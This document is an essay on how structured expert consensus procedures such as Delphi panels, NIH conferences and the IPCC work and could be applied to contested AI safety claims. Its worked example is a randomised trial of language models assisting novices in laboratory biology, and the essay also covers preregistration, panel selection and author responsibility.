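# Structured expert consensus procedures for contested technical claims about AI safety

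## What a structured consensus procedure is and when agreement is evidence

A structured consensus procedure is a way of finding out where experts agree and disagree on a disputed scientific question. The organisers break the question into single statements that a person can rate. They set the rules in advance, choose a panel of experts, collect the panel's ratings, often over several rounds, and publish each claim and its ratings as a finding, even when the panel was split. Medicine and climate science have used procedures of this kind for decades. People working on AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, have mostly relied on less structured methods that are easily mistaken for structured consensus procedures.

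One of these is the open letter. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries signed one calling for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Signatories endorse a letter as a whole, so a reader cannot tell how many of them would have backed each part alone, or how sure they were.

A one-off survey does better in that respect, since it puts separate questions to each person, but respondents never see one another's reasons and have no occasion to change their minds. Rishi Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, gives the example of a 2022 survey that asked natural language processing researchers about controversial matters such as industry influence and concerns about artificial general intelligence. A literature review gathers and weighs published evidence. The International AI Safety Report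 is the leading example in AI, and Bommasani would keep it to that job because it can record existing agreement, while forming new agreement is separate work.

A vote settles a motion by counting those for and against. Suppose a conference voted on whether laws should single out AI models by how much computation was used to train them. Bommasani finds that researchers fall into three camps on this question. Some think such thresholds are desirable if governments apply them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and some would accept them only alongside measures closer to the risk itself. In a yes-or-no vote, the third camp would have to join one of the others, and the tally would not show why. In *Minority Reports*, Haixin Dang (2023) objects to majority reporting in science because it can obscure the evidence and reasoning behind a result.

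### Origins

In the Delphi procedure, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the early 1950s. According to *The Delphi Technique*, its first notable use was in a Cold War project funded by the US Air Force. Dalkey and Helmer, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that opinions usually converged over the rounds. But a group can converge on a wrong answer. RAND also published Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

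Medicine used a more public procedure. The National Academies report that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began holding consensus development conferences in 1977 to evaluate biomedical technologies and practices. Each panel consisted of experts who were neither federal employees nor advocates for a side. They heard researchers present evidence, took part in a two-day public session and wrote a statement, according to Columbia University's *NIH consensus conferences*. The NIH had produced 118 such statements by 2007. It has since retired the programme, though other countries copied it, according to *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public*.

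The third precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988. Its authors work towards agreement by debating over repeated meetings, without voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and may set out the rival interpretations. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but according to Bommasani, the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

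### When agreement supports a claim

The simplest argument for trusting a group is mathematical. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group choosing by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists his two premises about the voters. They are competent, meaning each is more likely to be right than wrong, and independent, meaning roughly that one voter's error does not make another's more likely.

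Take 11 experts who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right whenever six or more of them are, so the probability is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of

C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k),

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 11. The sum comes to 0.753. Eleven mediocre judges are right about 75% of the time as a group, and 101 of them would be right about 98% of the time.

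If ten of the experts copy the eleventh, the vote is always unanimous, but it is right only 60% of the time, as often as that one person. Partial copying also lowers accuracy. If each of the ten follows the eleventh a quarter of the time and otherwise judges alone, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Adding more such followers lowers accuracy further, toward 60%. When the leader is wrong, each follower is right only 45% of the time (0.75 × 0.6), so the majority of a very large group is almost always wrong too.

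These are averages over all possible votes, but the reader of a finding usually knows how the panel split. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and each expert is equally reliable whichever is true. Each vote in the majority's margin then multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. An 8 to 3 split gives odds of about 7.6 to 1 (88%), a unanimous panel gives about 86 to 1 (99%), and a 6 to 5 split gives 60%, the same as a single expert. A unanimous panel whose members all copied one expert also gives only 60%, and a reader can't distinguish it from the independent panel by the votes alone. Competence matters as much as independence. If a common error in the field leaves each expert right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 independent experts is right about 25% of the time.

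Real panels rarely meet the independence premise, even when no member copies another. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that the members of many expert panels form their views from one shared body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads them all, and a bigger panel does not help. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between the premises of independence and competence. Such a tension could arise in practice because experts become competent largely by reading the same papers and learning the same methods.

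The number of experts who agree is therefore weak evidence until one knows how they came to agree. Boaz Miller (2013) argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that an outsider who cannot check a claim directly should defer to the experts only if the best explanation for their agreement is that they know the claim is true. This means ruling out three other explanations: the experts were lucky, they share a bias or have different biases that happen to favor the same conclusion, or they had reasons to present a common front whether or not the claim was true.

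The second possibility has occurred in medicine. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the actual cause was bacteria. Miller gives several unrelated reasons why the error lasted. A prominent scientist had published a supposed refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954, accepted physiology implied that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from lifelong antacids than they would have from one course of antibiotics.

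A 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation is an example of experts presenting a common front. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed badly about safe doses but hid this, partly because they feared physicists would claim the subject as their own and partly because they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller proposes three conditions, each a matter of degree, that together make knowledge the best explanation:

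- *Social calibration.* The experts use the same evidential standards, formal methods and basic picture of what they are studying, so that they are agreeing to the same thing. His counterexample is the 1994 Cairo conference on population, whose delegates could all accept a text on "reproductive rights" because each could read the term differently.
- *Apparent consilience of evidence.* Varied lines of evidence all seem to support the claim, and nobody has ignored or suppressed evidence against it.
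- *Social diversity.* The people who agree differ in background, interests and funding.

The last condition, diversity, matters even when the evidence lines up. In a thought experiment of Miller's, epidemiologists and chemists, using different methods, all find passive smoking harmless, but it then emerges that tobacco companies paid for every study. The evidence is as varied as before, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. Diversity also guards against influences that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a clinical trial.

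He rejects the stricter demand that experts reach their views independently, because it would count critical discussion against a group even though such discussion helps improve the group's conclusions. In any procedure with several rounds, panel members who see each other's reasons give up some independence, which is worthwhile only if they respond to those reasons rather than to how many people hold each view.

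### Doubts about consensus conferences

Miller's conditions concern agreement in a scientific community at large. The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that a meeting convened to reach agreement can produce agreement worth having. Her history of the medical conferences, summarised in Michael Wilde's review of her *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), led her to conclude that they tended to take place after researchers had already resolved the controversy. She regards them as rituals for announcing results with authority. In earlier work she argued that a conference cannot produce a sound agreement before the evidence is sufficient and has nothing left to do once the research community has agreed, so it can be useful only briefly. She also complained that nobody had checked whether the NIH's conclusions were more accurate than those of other methods.

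Wilde is not convinced that the evidence always settles the question before a panel meets. Conferences on the same question have reached conflicting conclusions, which is hard to explain if each panel merely announced a settled result. He suggests that a panel may contribute by judging whether results from one population apply to another, which the trials themselves do not show.

In *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, Jacob Stegenga (2014) thinks it is mostly impossible to check whether a panel reached the truth. The check would require an independent indicator of the truth, which would itself be evidence the panel should have weighed. He therefore judges conferences on more modest criteria. Inclusivity means considering all the available evidence. Evidential Complexity means assessing that evidence on several relevant features, such as freedom from bias and fit with other findings.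 Constraint means narrowing the range of opinion.

He finds conferences good at the first two and poor at Constraint. In 2006 the Public Health Agency of Canada brought virologists, clinicians, epidemiologists and occupational health experts together for two days to decide whether influenza spreads mainly by touch or through the air. They examined the evidence thoroughly but did not settle the question, and similar meetings elsewhere did no better. The radiation geneticists disagreed even more. Their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than 1,000, yet they claimed in their report that they had no disagreement on fundamental conclusions.

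Two cases are weak support for a general verdict, and Stegenga allows that the IPCC may have achieved Constraint despite discordant evidence. But his argument conflicts with Miller's, because making a panel more varied makes its agreement stronger evidence and also harder to reach. Stegenga would stop widening a panel once it has all the evidence and all the relevant ways of judging it. Miller's tobacco case suggests a reason to keep going, since a panel could have all the evidence and still agree only because its members share a funder. A procedure that publishes disagreements can use the wider panel, because it does not fail when the experts disagree.

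In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, Solomon also accepts that agreement among experts can be additional evidence for their conclusions, but she warns against treating it as certainty.

### Why AI safety claims are hard

Many of the claims that matter most in AI safety concern systems that nobody has built. *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (The Straits Times, September 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, separates what scientists know about the risks from what can only be "plausibly extrapolated", and says that experts still disagree about the latter. Applying the results of experiments on present models to future ones requires an assumption about how the two resemble each other. If everyone on a panel makes the same assumption, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than one person's opinion.

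Results also become outdated within months, because a study of one model may no longer hold for its successor. This is Wilde's problem of carrying results from one population to another, except that here the population keeps changing. In medicine, Solomon's window closes when researchers reach agreement by themselves, but in AI the evidence may shift before they do. The fast pace partly compensates for this, because a claim about what next year's systems will do can be checked next year, and Stegenga concedes that his argument against measuring accuracy does not apply where an independent indicator of the truth exists.

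Bommasani places his hopes in NeurIPS, the large annual AI research conference, but acknowledges that it depends heavily on industry money and has industry people among its leaders and attendees. He thinks the conference can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it already applies to peer review. Such rules are not enough by Miller's standard, which is whether people without ties to the companies reach the same conclusion. Excluding company researchers would be a poor remedy, because they often know the systems best.

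Definitions are in dispute too. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of certain models to carry out evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed which evaluations those are. Experts who all agree that a model needs state-of-the-art testing may, like the Cairo delegates, mean different things by it.

Bommasani nonetheless holds that consensus is possible. He defines it as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time, and he knows of no established process for forming it on AI policy. He proposes that NeurIPS try a standing working group, a dedicated track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after. He tries to answer the objection that AI researchers disagree too deeply for any of this to work. He notes that some expect AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027, while others consider it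 an important but normal technology.

He replies first that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and reached consensus only through sustained effort. Second, people who disagree fundamentally can still find common ground, for instance on the need for better measurement. Third, experts can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty before they agree on the answer. For example, the International AI Safety Report records broad agreement that the risk of openly released AI should be judged by how much it adds to existing risk, although experts disagree about how much that is.

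The climate comparison is the weakest of these. Evidence accumulated over the same decades in which the IPCC met, so Solomon's dilemma applies, and the evidence may have produced the agreement regardless of the meetings. The other two replies are sound but only partly answer the objection. Agreement on what to measure is social calibration in Miller's sense. It makes later agreement meaningful, and a field with disputed definitions needs it badly, but people who expect mass displacement by 2027 and people who expect a normal technology could agree on what to measure and still disagree as much as before about what will happen.

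Bommasani also reports the criticism that IPCC authors, because they must agree, tend to concentrate on expected outcomes, for which they have numerical estimates, and that this can keep extreme possibilities out of the text. He observes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. If a panel on AI safety published only the claims it agreed on, it would probably leave out the claims that set off the dispute.

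## Writing the claims and fixing the rules in advance

Before a panel can rate a dispute, someone has to write it out as claims, and what looks like one dispute is often several. For example, people disagree about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help novices do laboratory biology. Biosecurity specialists worry that an untrained person could use a chatbot's advice to produce a dangerous virus. But one side may be talking about an experiment from last year while the other is talking about models not yet released.

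### The evidence a panel would face

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of the question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked without instruction on five tasks. Three of these formed a core sequence modelled on making a virus, and the researchers declared in advance that their main measure of success would be completing all three. The staff who scored the work did not know which group it came from.

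Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the comparison is weak evidence in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

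Other measures favored the group with language models. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and a larger share of its members completed the step in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that a novice with a language model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how low completion rates were, so some panel members would give it less weight.

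Hong and colleagues also caution against applying the result too widely. They supplied the equipment and materials and let participants do each task separately, so nobody had to set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. They note that more capable tools have appeared since the trial and advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

### One dispute, four claims

An organiser could turn the dispute into these claims:

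- *Existing evidence.* "In the 2025 trial, access to language models did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed the core sequence."
- *Cause.* "Access to mid-2025 language models makes novices more likely to complete a typical laboratory task than internet access alone."
- *Forecast.* "If researchers repeat the trial in 2030 with the leading models of that year, at least 10% of the language-model group will complete the core sequence."
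- *Policy.* "Developers should make their models refuse detailed help with hazardous laboratory work, even if some legitimate researchers lose that help too."

Experts should agree on the claim about existing evidence whatever their fears about AI, since they only have to read the paper. They can still disagree about the causal claim even if they accept every number in the paper. One expert may focus on the lack of effect on the main measure and an interval that includes zero, while another notes that the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect and showed a consistent lead on the intermediate steps. Their background beliefs also matter, especially about how much laboratory work a person can learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which supports the view that much of the skill has to be learned by watching.

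The forecast also requires judging how quickly the models, and people's skill in using them, will improve. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put questions of this kind to 77 people: biosecurity experts, virologists, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Before the results came out, the median predictions were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core sequence. After learning the results, they gave a median prediction of 11% for the language-model group in a 2030 repeat, with the middle half of their answers between 8% and 15%. The 10% in the sample claim falls inside that range, so the claim is worth putting to a similar panel because its members would probably disagree about it.

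Opinions differ far more about rare disasters. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability that in 2028 humans would cause a disease outbreak, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. In the first survey the median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

The policy claim depends on values as well as predictions. Two experts with identical forecasts could still disagree about how much legitimate research is worth giving up, or whether refusals would stop a determined person. An expert who rejects the causal claim might still support the policy as a precaution with little downside. Ratings of the policy therefore don't show what panel members think about the facts, so organisers have to collect and publish policy and factual judgements separately.

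Organisers can also ask participants how the claims depend on one another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that language models had reached certain capabilities or that certain safeguards were in place. Parry and colleagues did the same with the trial, asking people to imagine a repeat in 2026 in which 25% of the language-model group succeeded but only 5% of the internet group did. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

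Answers like these identify the cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute. The trial is a crux for many of these people, but a modest one, since a fivefold effect in the laboratory only about doubled their estimate of the danger. They reacted similarly to the actual result. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after seeing it, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it.

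### How claims go wrong

The most common fault in a claim is vagueness. Suppose a panel is asked whether "Language models help novices with biology." One member might reject the claim with the laboratory trial in mind. Another might accept it because of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which found that novices solving biology problems at a computer were 4.16 times as accurate with language models as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two experts would appear to disagree, although each might accept the other's claim once it was spelled out. Vague wording can also create false agreement, as "reproductive rights" did among the Cairo delegates. A claim should therefore name the people, the models, the comparison and the outcome. A claim about "meaningful uplift", the field's term for a worthwhile improvement in what people can do, also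 needs a number, because, as Hong and colleagues note, there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful.

A double-barrelled claim combines two assertions that an expert may want to rate differently. An expert who accepts only the first half of "Language models raise novices' success in the laboratory and so make an outbreak more likely" cannot express that in a single rating. Alternatives joined by "or" cause a similar problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at various levels of severity over five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Two experts who both answered 10% might have had very different events in mind. Saeri and colleagues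 acknowledge this, and add that the thresholds may not be equally severe.

The same study shows two other ways wording can spoil a rating. The categories "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities" overlapped, so an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could belong in both. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, which the severity scale did not cover, so the organisers told the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a firm view of the risk, and Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main chart.

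Some claims are so weak that almost everyone on any panel would accept them, such as "Language models may help some novices with some laboratory tasks", and nobody would learn anything from their agreement. Counting these claims also exaggerates consensus, since a report that included nine of them for every one in dispute could announce consensus on 90% of its claims. Before a claim goes to the panel, organisers can look for a well-informed person who rejects it. If there is no such person, the claim belongs in the background material.

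Removing vagueness makes claims longer, which may affect how panel members rate them. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, cite a recommendation to keep each statement to 25 words, and an earlier study in which longer and more abstract statements received more moderate ratings. A wordy claim might therefore make a polarised panel appear moderate. Organisers can keep the claim short and put the definitions in a note that every panel member reads first. Schifano and Niederberger also report evidence that the order of the questions affects the answers, and some researchers recommend randomising it.

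It also matters whose words the statements use. In *Clinical stakeholders' opinions on the use of selective decontamination*, a Delphi study of a disputed treatment for preventing infection in intensive care, the researchers first interviewed people and used the interviewees' phrases where they could. They wanted a balance of statements for and against the treatment, but got 33 that raised concerns, eight in favour and 11 neutral. Still, each statement summarised a belief that someone had expressed, which an organiser working alone can't guarantee.

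Rewording a good claim between rounds can make it worse. *Return on investment from quality improvement programmes in mental healthcare* warns of "forced consensus" when organisers rephrase statements that have divided the panel. Changing "makes novices more likely" to "may make some novices more likely" would probably bring the causal claim over any agreement threshold, even if no panellist had changed their mind about language models.

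### What to settle before the first rating

The usual protection is preregistration, which means the organisers publish a dated plan containing the questions, the rules and the analysis before they collect any ratings. For an expert panel, the plan has to cover at least the following.

- *Claims.* The plan gives the full text of each one, says who may amend it, and says when an amendment is large enough to make it a new claim.
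- *Recruitment.* It states who qualifies, who picks them and how many invitations will go out. Otherwise organisers could add sympathetic members after seeing the first ratings.
- *Scales.* Studies that Schifano and Niederberger cite obtained different amounts of consensus from scales of different lengths, so the plan should state the number of points, their labels and whether experts may answer "don't know".
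- *Threshold.* The plan defines agreement as a number, because a set of ratings can pass one reasonable rule and fail another.
- *Number of rounds.* A fixed maximum keeps organisers from going on until people give in.
- *Stopping rule.* This says what ends the process early, and whether a claim that has passed once must pass again.
- *Dropouts.* Suppose 14 of 20 experts accept a claim, and then four of the six who reject it leave. Agreement rises from 70% to 87.5% although nobody has been persuaded. The plan should say whether the final percentage will count the people who left.
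- *Dissent.* It says what the organisers will publish about claims that fail, and how people who reject a successful claim can put their reasons on record.

Rules on dissent can allow for more outcomes than pass and fail. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, use a category called conditional consensus for claims that experts rate differently even though their reasons agree about when the claim holds. The causal claim about language models might fit this category if the experts who rated it low pictured a novice who had to equip a laboratory, and those who rated it high pictured a novice who already had one. In their study, however, the facilitator alone decided when to move a divided claim into this category, and a facilitator who wants agreement could do so too readily. A preregistered plan should specify what the experts' reasons must have in common before anyone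 can reclassify a claim.

A public plan makes it hard to lower the threshold or drop an awkward claim without anyone noticing. The stopping rule can matter too, as it did in the development of *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a checklist for reporting consensus studies in health research. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) registered the project in advance and put the proposed checklist items to a Delphi panel. At least 80% of respondents had to accept an item in two rounds. An item about describing the role of patients and the public received 87.5% support in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76% in the third. Without the two-round rule, the organisers could have declared consensus after the first round.

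The item failed under the rules, but the 11 members of the steering committee thought it too important to leave out and voted unanimously to restore it to the checklist. The protocol had left the final checklist to them, and they published the votes and their reasons. A panel's verdict binds the organisers only if the plan says so, so a reader should check who makes the final decision.

Preregistration cannot repair a badly written claim or correct an error that the whole panel shares. Organisers can also still choose a lenient threshold or a friendly panel before they register the plan, and they cannot foresee everything. Hong and colleagues relaxed the standard for success on one of their tasks after the trial had ended, but before they knew which participants had used language models, and they disclosed the change. Panel organisers could adopt the same rule and amend the plan only before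 they see the ratings that the amendment would affect. Panels on AI questions would probably need such a rule, since a developer may release a new model between two rounds.

### Preregistered panels in psychology

Psychologists have run several panels in this way. *A consensus-based transparency checklist* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2019) lists what behavioural and social scientists should disclose about how they did a study. The team preregistered its method and analysis, and used a "reactive" Delphi, in which experts respond to a prepared list instead of producing their own. Forty-five journal editors and 18 advocates of open science evaluated the initial items. The organisers then deleted, added and reworded items until agreement was high enough and no strong counterargument remained against any of them. The final checklist has 36 items, with a shorter 12-item version, and the team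 posted the anonymised ratings online. Whether a counterargument is strong is a matter of judgement, however, so a plan that includes this test leaves the organisers with discretion even if they register it in advance.

Two years later, many of the same researchers followed a stricter plan to develop guidance for projects in which several teams analyse the same data independently (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021, *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*). They posted the plan in November 2020 and sent out the rating survey the following February. Experts rated ten recommended practices from 1 to 9. A practice had support if its median rating was at least 6, and consensus if the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the ratings, was no more than 2. All ten passed in the first round with medians of 8 or more, so under the plan there was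 no second round.

The rules were exemplary, but the unanimity is less impressive than it looks. The organisers had invited members of the earlier transparency panel and people who had run such projects, and the experts could comment on and edit the draft before they rated it. Aczel and colleagues themselves suggest that this involvement may explain the high agreement. Their definition of consensus could also hide a minority. If 11 of the 48 experts had given a practice the lowest possible rating and the other 37 an 8, the interquartile range would still have been zero.

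*The process of replication target selection in psychology* describes a preregistered expert panel that considered 18 factors that might guide the choice of which studies to repeat. A factor was accepted if its median rating was at least 7 with an interquartile range of 2 or less, and rejected if the median was below 7 with the same narrow spread. These rules let the organisers distinguish agreement that a factor was unimportant from a failure to agree. After three rounds, the panel had accepted 13 factors and rejected four. Ratings of the remaining factor still ranged from 1 to 9, and the organisers reported no consensus on it.

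### Reporting standards

Many consensus studies leave out information that readers need to judge them. *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators* covers 80 studies. Of these, 77% specified how they defined consensus, and only 31% gave response rates for every round. Among the 287 more recent health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 62% did not say how the researchers analysed the experts' written comments.

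Organisers who follow ACCORD, a 35-item reporting guideline, define consensus and justify the definition, describe the steering committee's part in decisions, explain departures from the protocol, list every item they changed or removed during the study, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest. They must also say whether they registered the study, but registration is optional. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* recommends it as best practice, because readers can then see what changed and consider how it affected the result.

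A second standard, DELPHISTAR, covers Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, developed it using their own Delphi panel, which began with 91 experts and finished with 56. Its 38 items include the criterion for ending the study and the handling of dissent. The standard leaves out items on how organisers deal with refusals and dropouts (73% support) and on making the data available (61%) because they missed the 75% threshold.

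AI safety falls outside the stated scope of both DELPHISTAR and ACCORD. Gattrell and colleagues say ACCORD is not for use outside health, although little in its wording is specific to medicine. An AI safety panel could reasonably follow DELPHISTAR for reporting its rounds and ACCORD for reporting conflicts of interest, given the field's ties to industry. Both are reporting standards, so a study with badly written claims and a one-sided panel could still satisfy every item, though the reporting would make these flaws easier to spot.

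No known AI safety report combines preregistration, a separate rating for each finding, and author tiers (named classes of contributor, each with a stated degree of responsibility for the text). Saeri and colleagues' study has some of these features. It reports separate ratings for each risk and distinguishes the core team's contributions from those of the other authors. It also ran for three rounds and makes its data public. But its experts rated broad categories of risk, which are harder to define precisely than single claims. Parry and colleagues had their forecasters record in advance how various trial results would change their estimates of outbreak risk. This commits experts to their reasoning much as preregistration commits organisers to their rules, and an AI safety panel could ask for both.

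## Choosing the experts and stating what each author vouches for

Organisers can set every claim and threshold in advance and still decide the result by choosing who sits on the panel. Suppose 90% of the experts in one camp would accept a claim, but only 30% of those in a second camp would. A panel of 20 with 15 members from the first camp should produce about 15 acceptances, or 75%, which was the pass mark for items in DELPHISTAR. The expected figure is 60% with ten members from each camp and 45% with only five from the first, both below the pass mark.

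A reader who sees 100 contributors listed on the finished report may assume that all 100 endorse it, when some wrote a chapter, others commented on a draft and a few supplied a single graph.

### Ways of recruiting a panel

Governments and observer organisations nominate the IPCC's authors, and the scientists elected to lead its work choose among the nominees. Governments are probably more willing to use a report if they helped choose who wrote it. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement can make a panel lose its scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to them. UN member states argued over this when they set up a scientific panel on AI. Developing countries, whose bloc Oweke had represented in AI negotiations, wanted more say in nominating the experts, while richer countries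 opposed any channel for government influence.

Letting governments nominate the experts can also bias the ratings. A government that hopes to attract AI companies has a reason to prefer experts who think the risks are manageable, and one that wants strict international rules has a reason to prefer experts who are alarmed. If thirty governments nominate one expert each, the experts may differ in nationality but all have trained in the same few departments.

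The UN held an open call for members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the autumn of 2025. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technologies office reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

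About one applicant in 65 got a place. With that many applicants, the selectors could have assembled a well-qualified panel of almost any leaning, so an open call does little to guarantee balance. The selection criteria matter more. They included expertise, a mix of disciplines, geographical and gender balance, and the inclusion of developing countries, with "due consideration" for nominations from governments, but not balance between views on AI risk.

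The UN also allowed no more than two members of any nationality. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists two American and two Chinese members, although companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The cap limits nationality more than institutional affiliation, since eight of the 40 members hold posts at universities in the United States. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes membership as unpaid, which favors people whose employers will let them do the work on salary.

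Organisers who distrust both governments and selection committees could rank researchers by how often others cite them. This is hard to rig in the short run and easy for outsiders to check. But citations measure influence, and researchers who share an error cite one another. A panel on peptic ulcers picked this way in 1970, before bacteria were known to be a major cause, would probably have been full of specialists in stomach acid. Citation counts are also a poor guide to relevance, because the most cited people in AI are mostly experts on machine learning, while judging the claims about novices in a laboratory requires virologists and people who have taught beginners laboratory techniques.

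Another option is to recruit deliberately from opposing camps. The NIH conferences instead barred advocates from the panel. That is workable in medicine, where a competent clinician can judge a trial of a treatment they have no stake in, but it is harder in AI safety, where nearly everyone who has studied the main claims has taken a public position on them. Agreement on a claim across both camps also satisfies Miller's condition of diversity better than agreement within either camp would.

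Balancing the panel also has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide what the camps are and who represents them, and a small camp given half the seats will look like half the field. The percentage of members who accept a claim then no longer estimates how common the view is among experts. In the example above, a panel with ten members from each camp would report 60% acceptance, which describes neither camp. Organisers can fix this by publishing the ratings for each camp separately, 90% and 30%. Members would need to declare their camp before the first round, since otherwise the organisers could draw the boundary after seeing the votes.

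These methods can be combined. An open call finds people the organisers have never heard of, published criteria let others check the selection, and reserved seats keep one camp from taking over.

### What the IPCC's authors sign for

IPCC reports are too long for any author to check every line, so the organisation divides responsibility by role. Its procedures give coordinating lead authors overall responsibility for a major section, usually a chapter. Lead authors produce their assigned parts of that section using the best information available. Contributing authors prepare text, graphs or data on particular points, which the lead authors work into the draft. Contributing authors therefore vouch only for the material they supplied, not for the chapter's conclusions.

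Review editors vouch for the handling of criticism, not for the science itself. They check that the authors have properly considered the substantive comments from outside experts and governments, advise the authors on contentious issues, and report in writing on the review.

The system still credits authors by chapter. A lead author's name shows that they helped write the chapter and did not withdraw from it, but not how confident they were in each finding. A panel that rates each claim separately can fill that gap, provided somebody also takes responsibility for the text around the ratings.

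### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Bengio as chair, with two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group, supported by senior advisers, an advisory panel and outside reviewers.

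The writing group includes people with opposing views, whether or not this was planned. Its members include Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a normal technology, and Tom Davidson, who has argued that AI could rapidly speed up its own development. Bommasani is also a member, so he is not an independent judge when he presents the report as the field's leading review of evidence.

The Expert Advisory Panel consists of representatives nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Its task was to advise the chair, and it "provided technical feedback only". The writers considered comments from the panel and the other reviewers and used them where they thought it appropriate. A government could therefore comment through the adviser it nominated, but it did not have the say over wording that governments have at the IPCC.

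It is less clear who is responsible for the final text. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team jointly had full discretion over the content, but also that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report. They add that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, of any individual writer or adviser, or of any government that supported it. The chair is therefore responsible for a text he may not fully agree with. This is reasonable for the editor of a literature review, who has to describe the evidence fairly even where he would weigh it differently. But because of the disclaimer, readers can't cite a sentence in the report as the opinion of any particular person, let alone of the more than 100 experts who guided it.

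The United States did not back the second edition, although the Department of Commerce had been named on the first. Bengio said that American officials gave feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content, and the department did not answer a request for comment. The refusal is weak evidence about the science, since the report was never a statement of any government's views, but it could affect how much American officials use the report. A procedure should list political support separately from expert agreement, because a country can withdraw its support without any scientist having changed a judgement, and its support adds nothing to the evidence for a finding.

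### The UN panel

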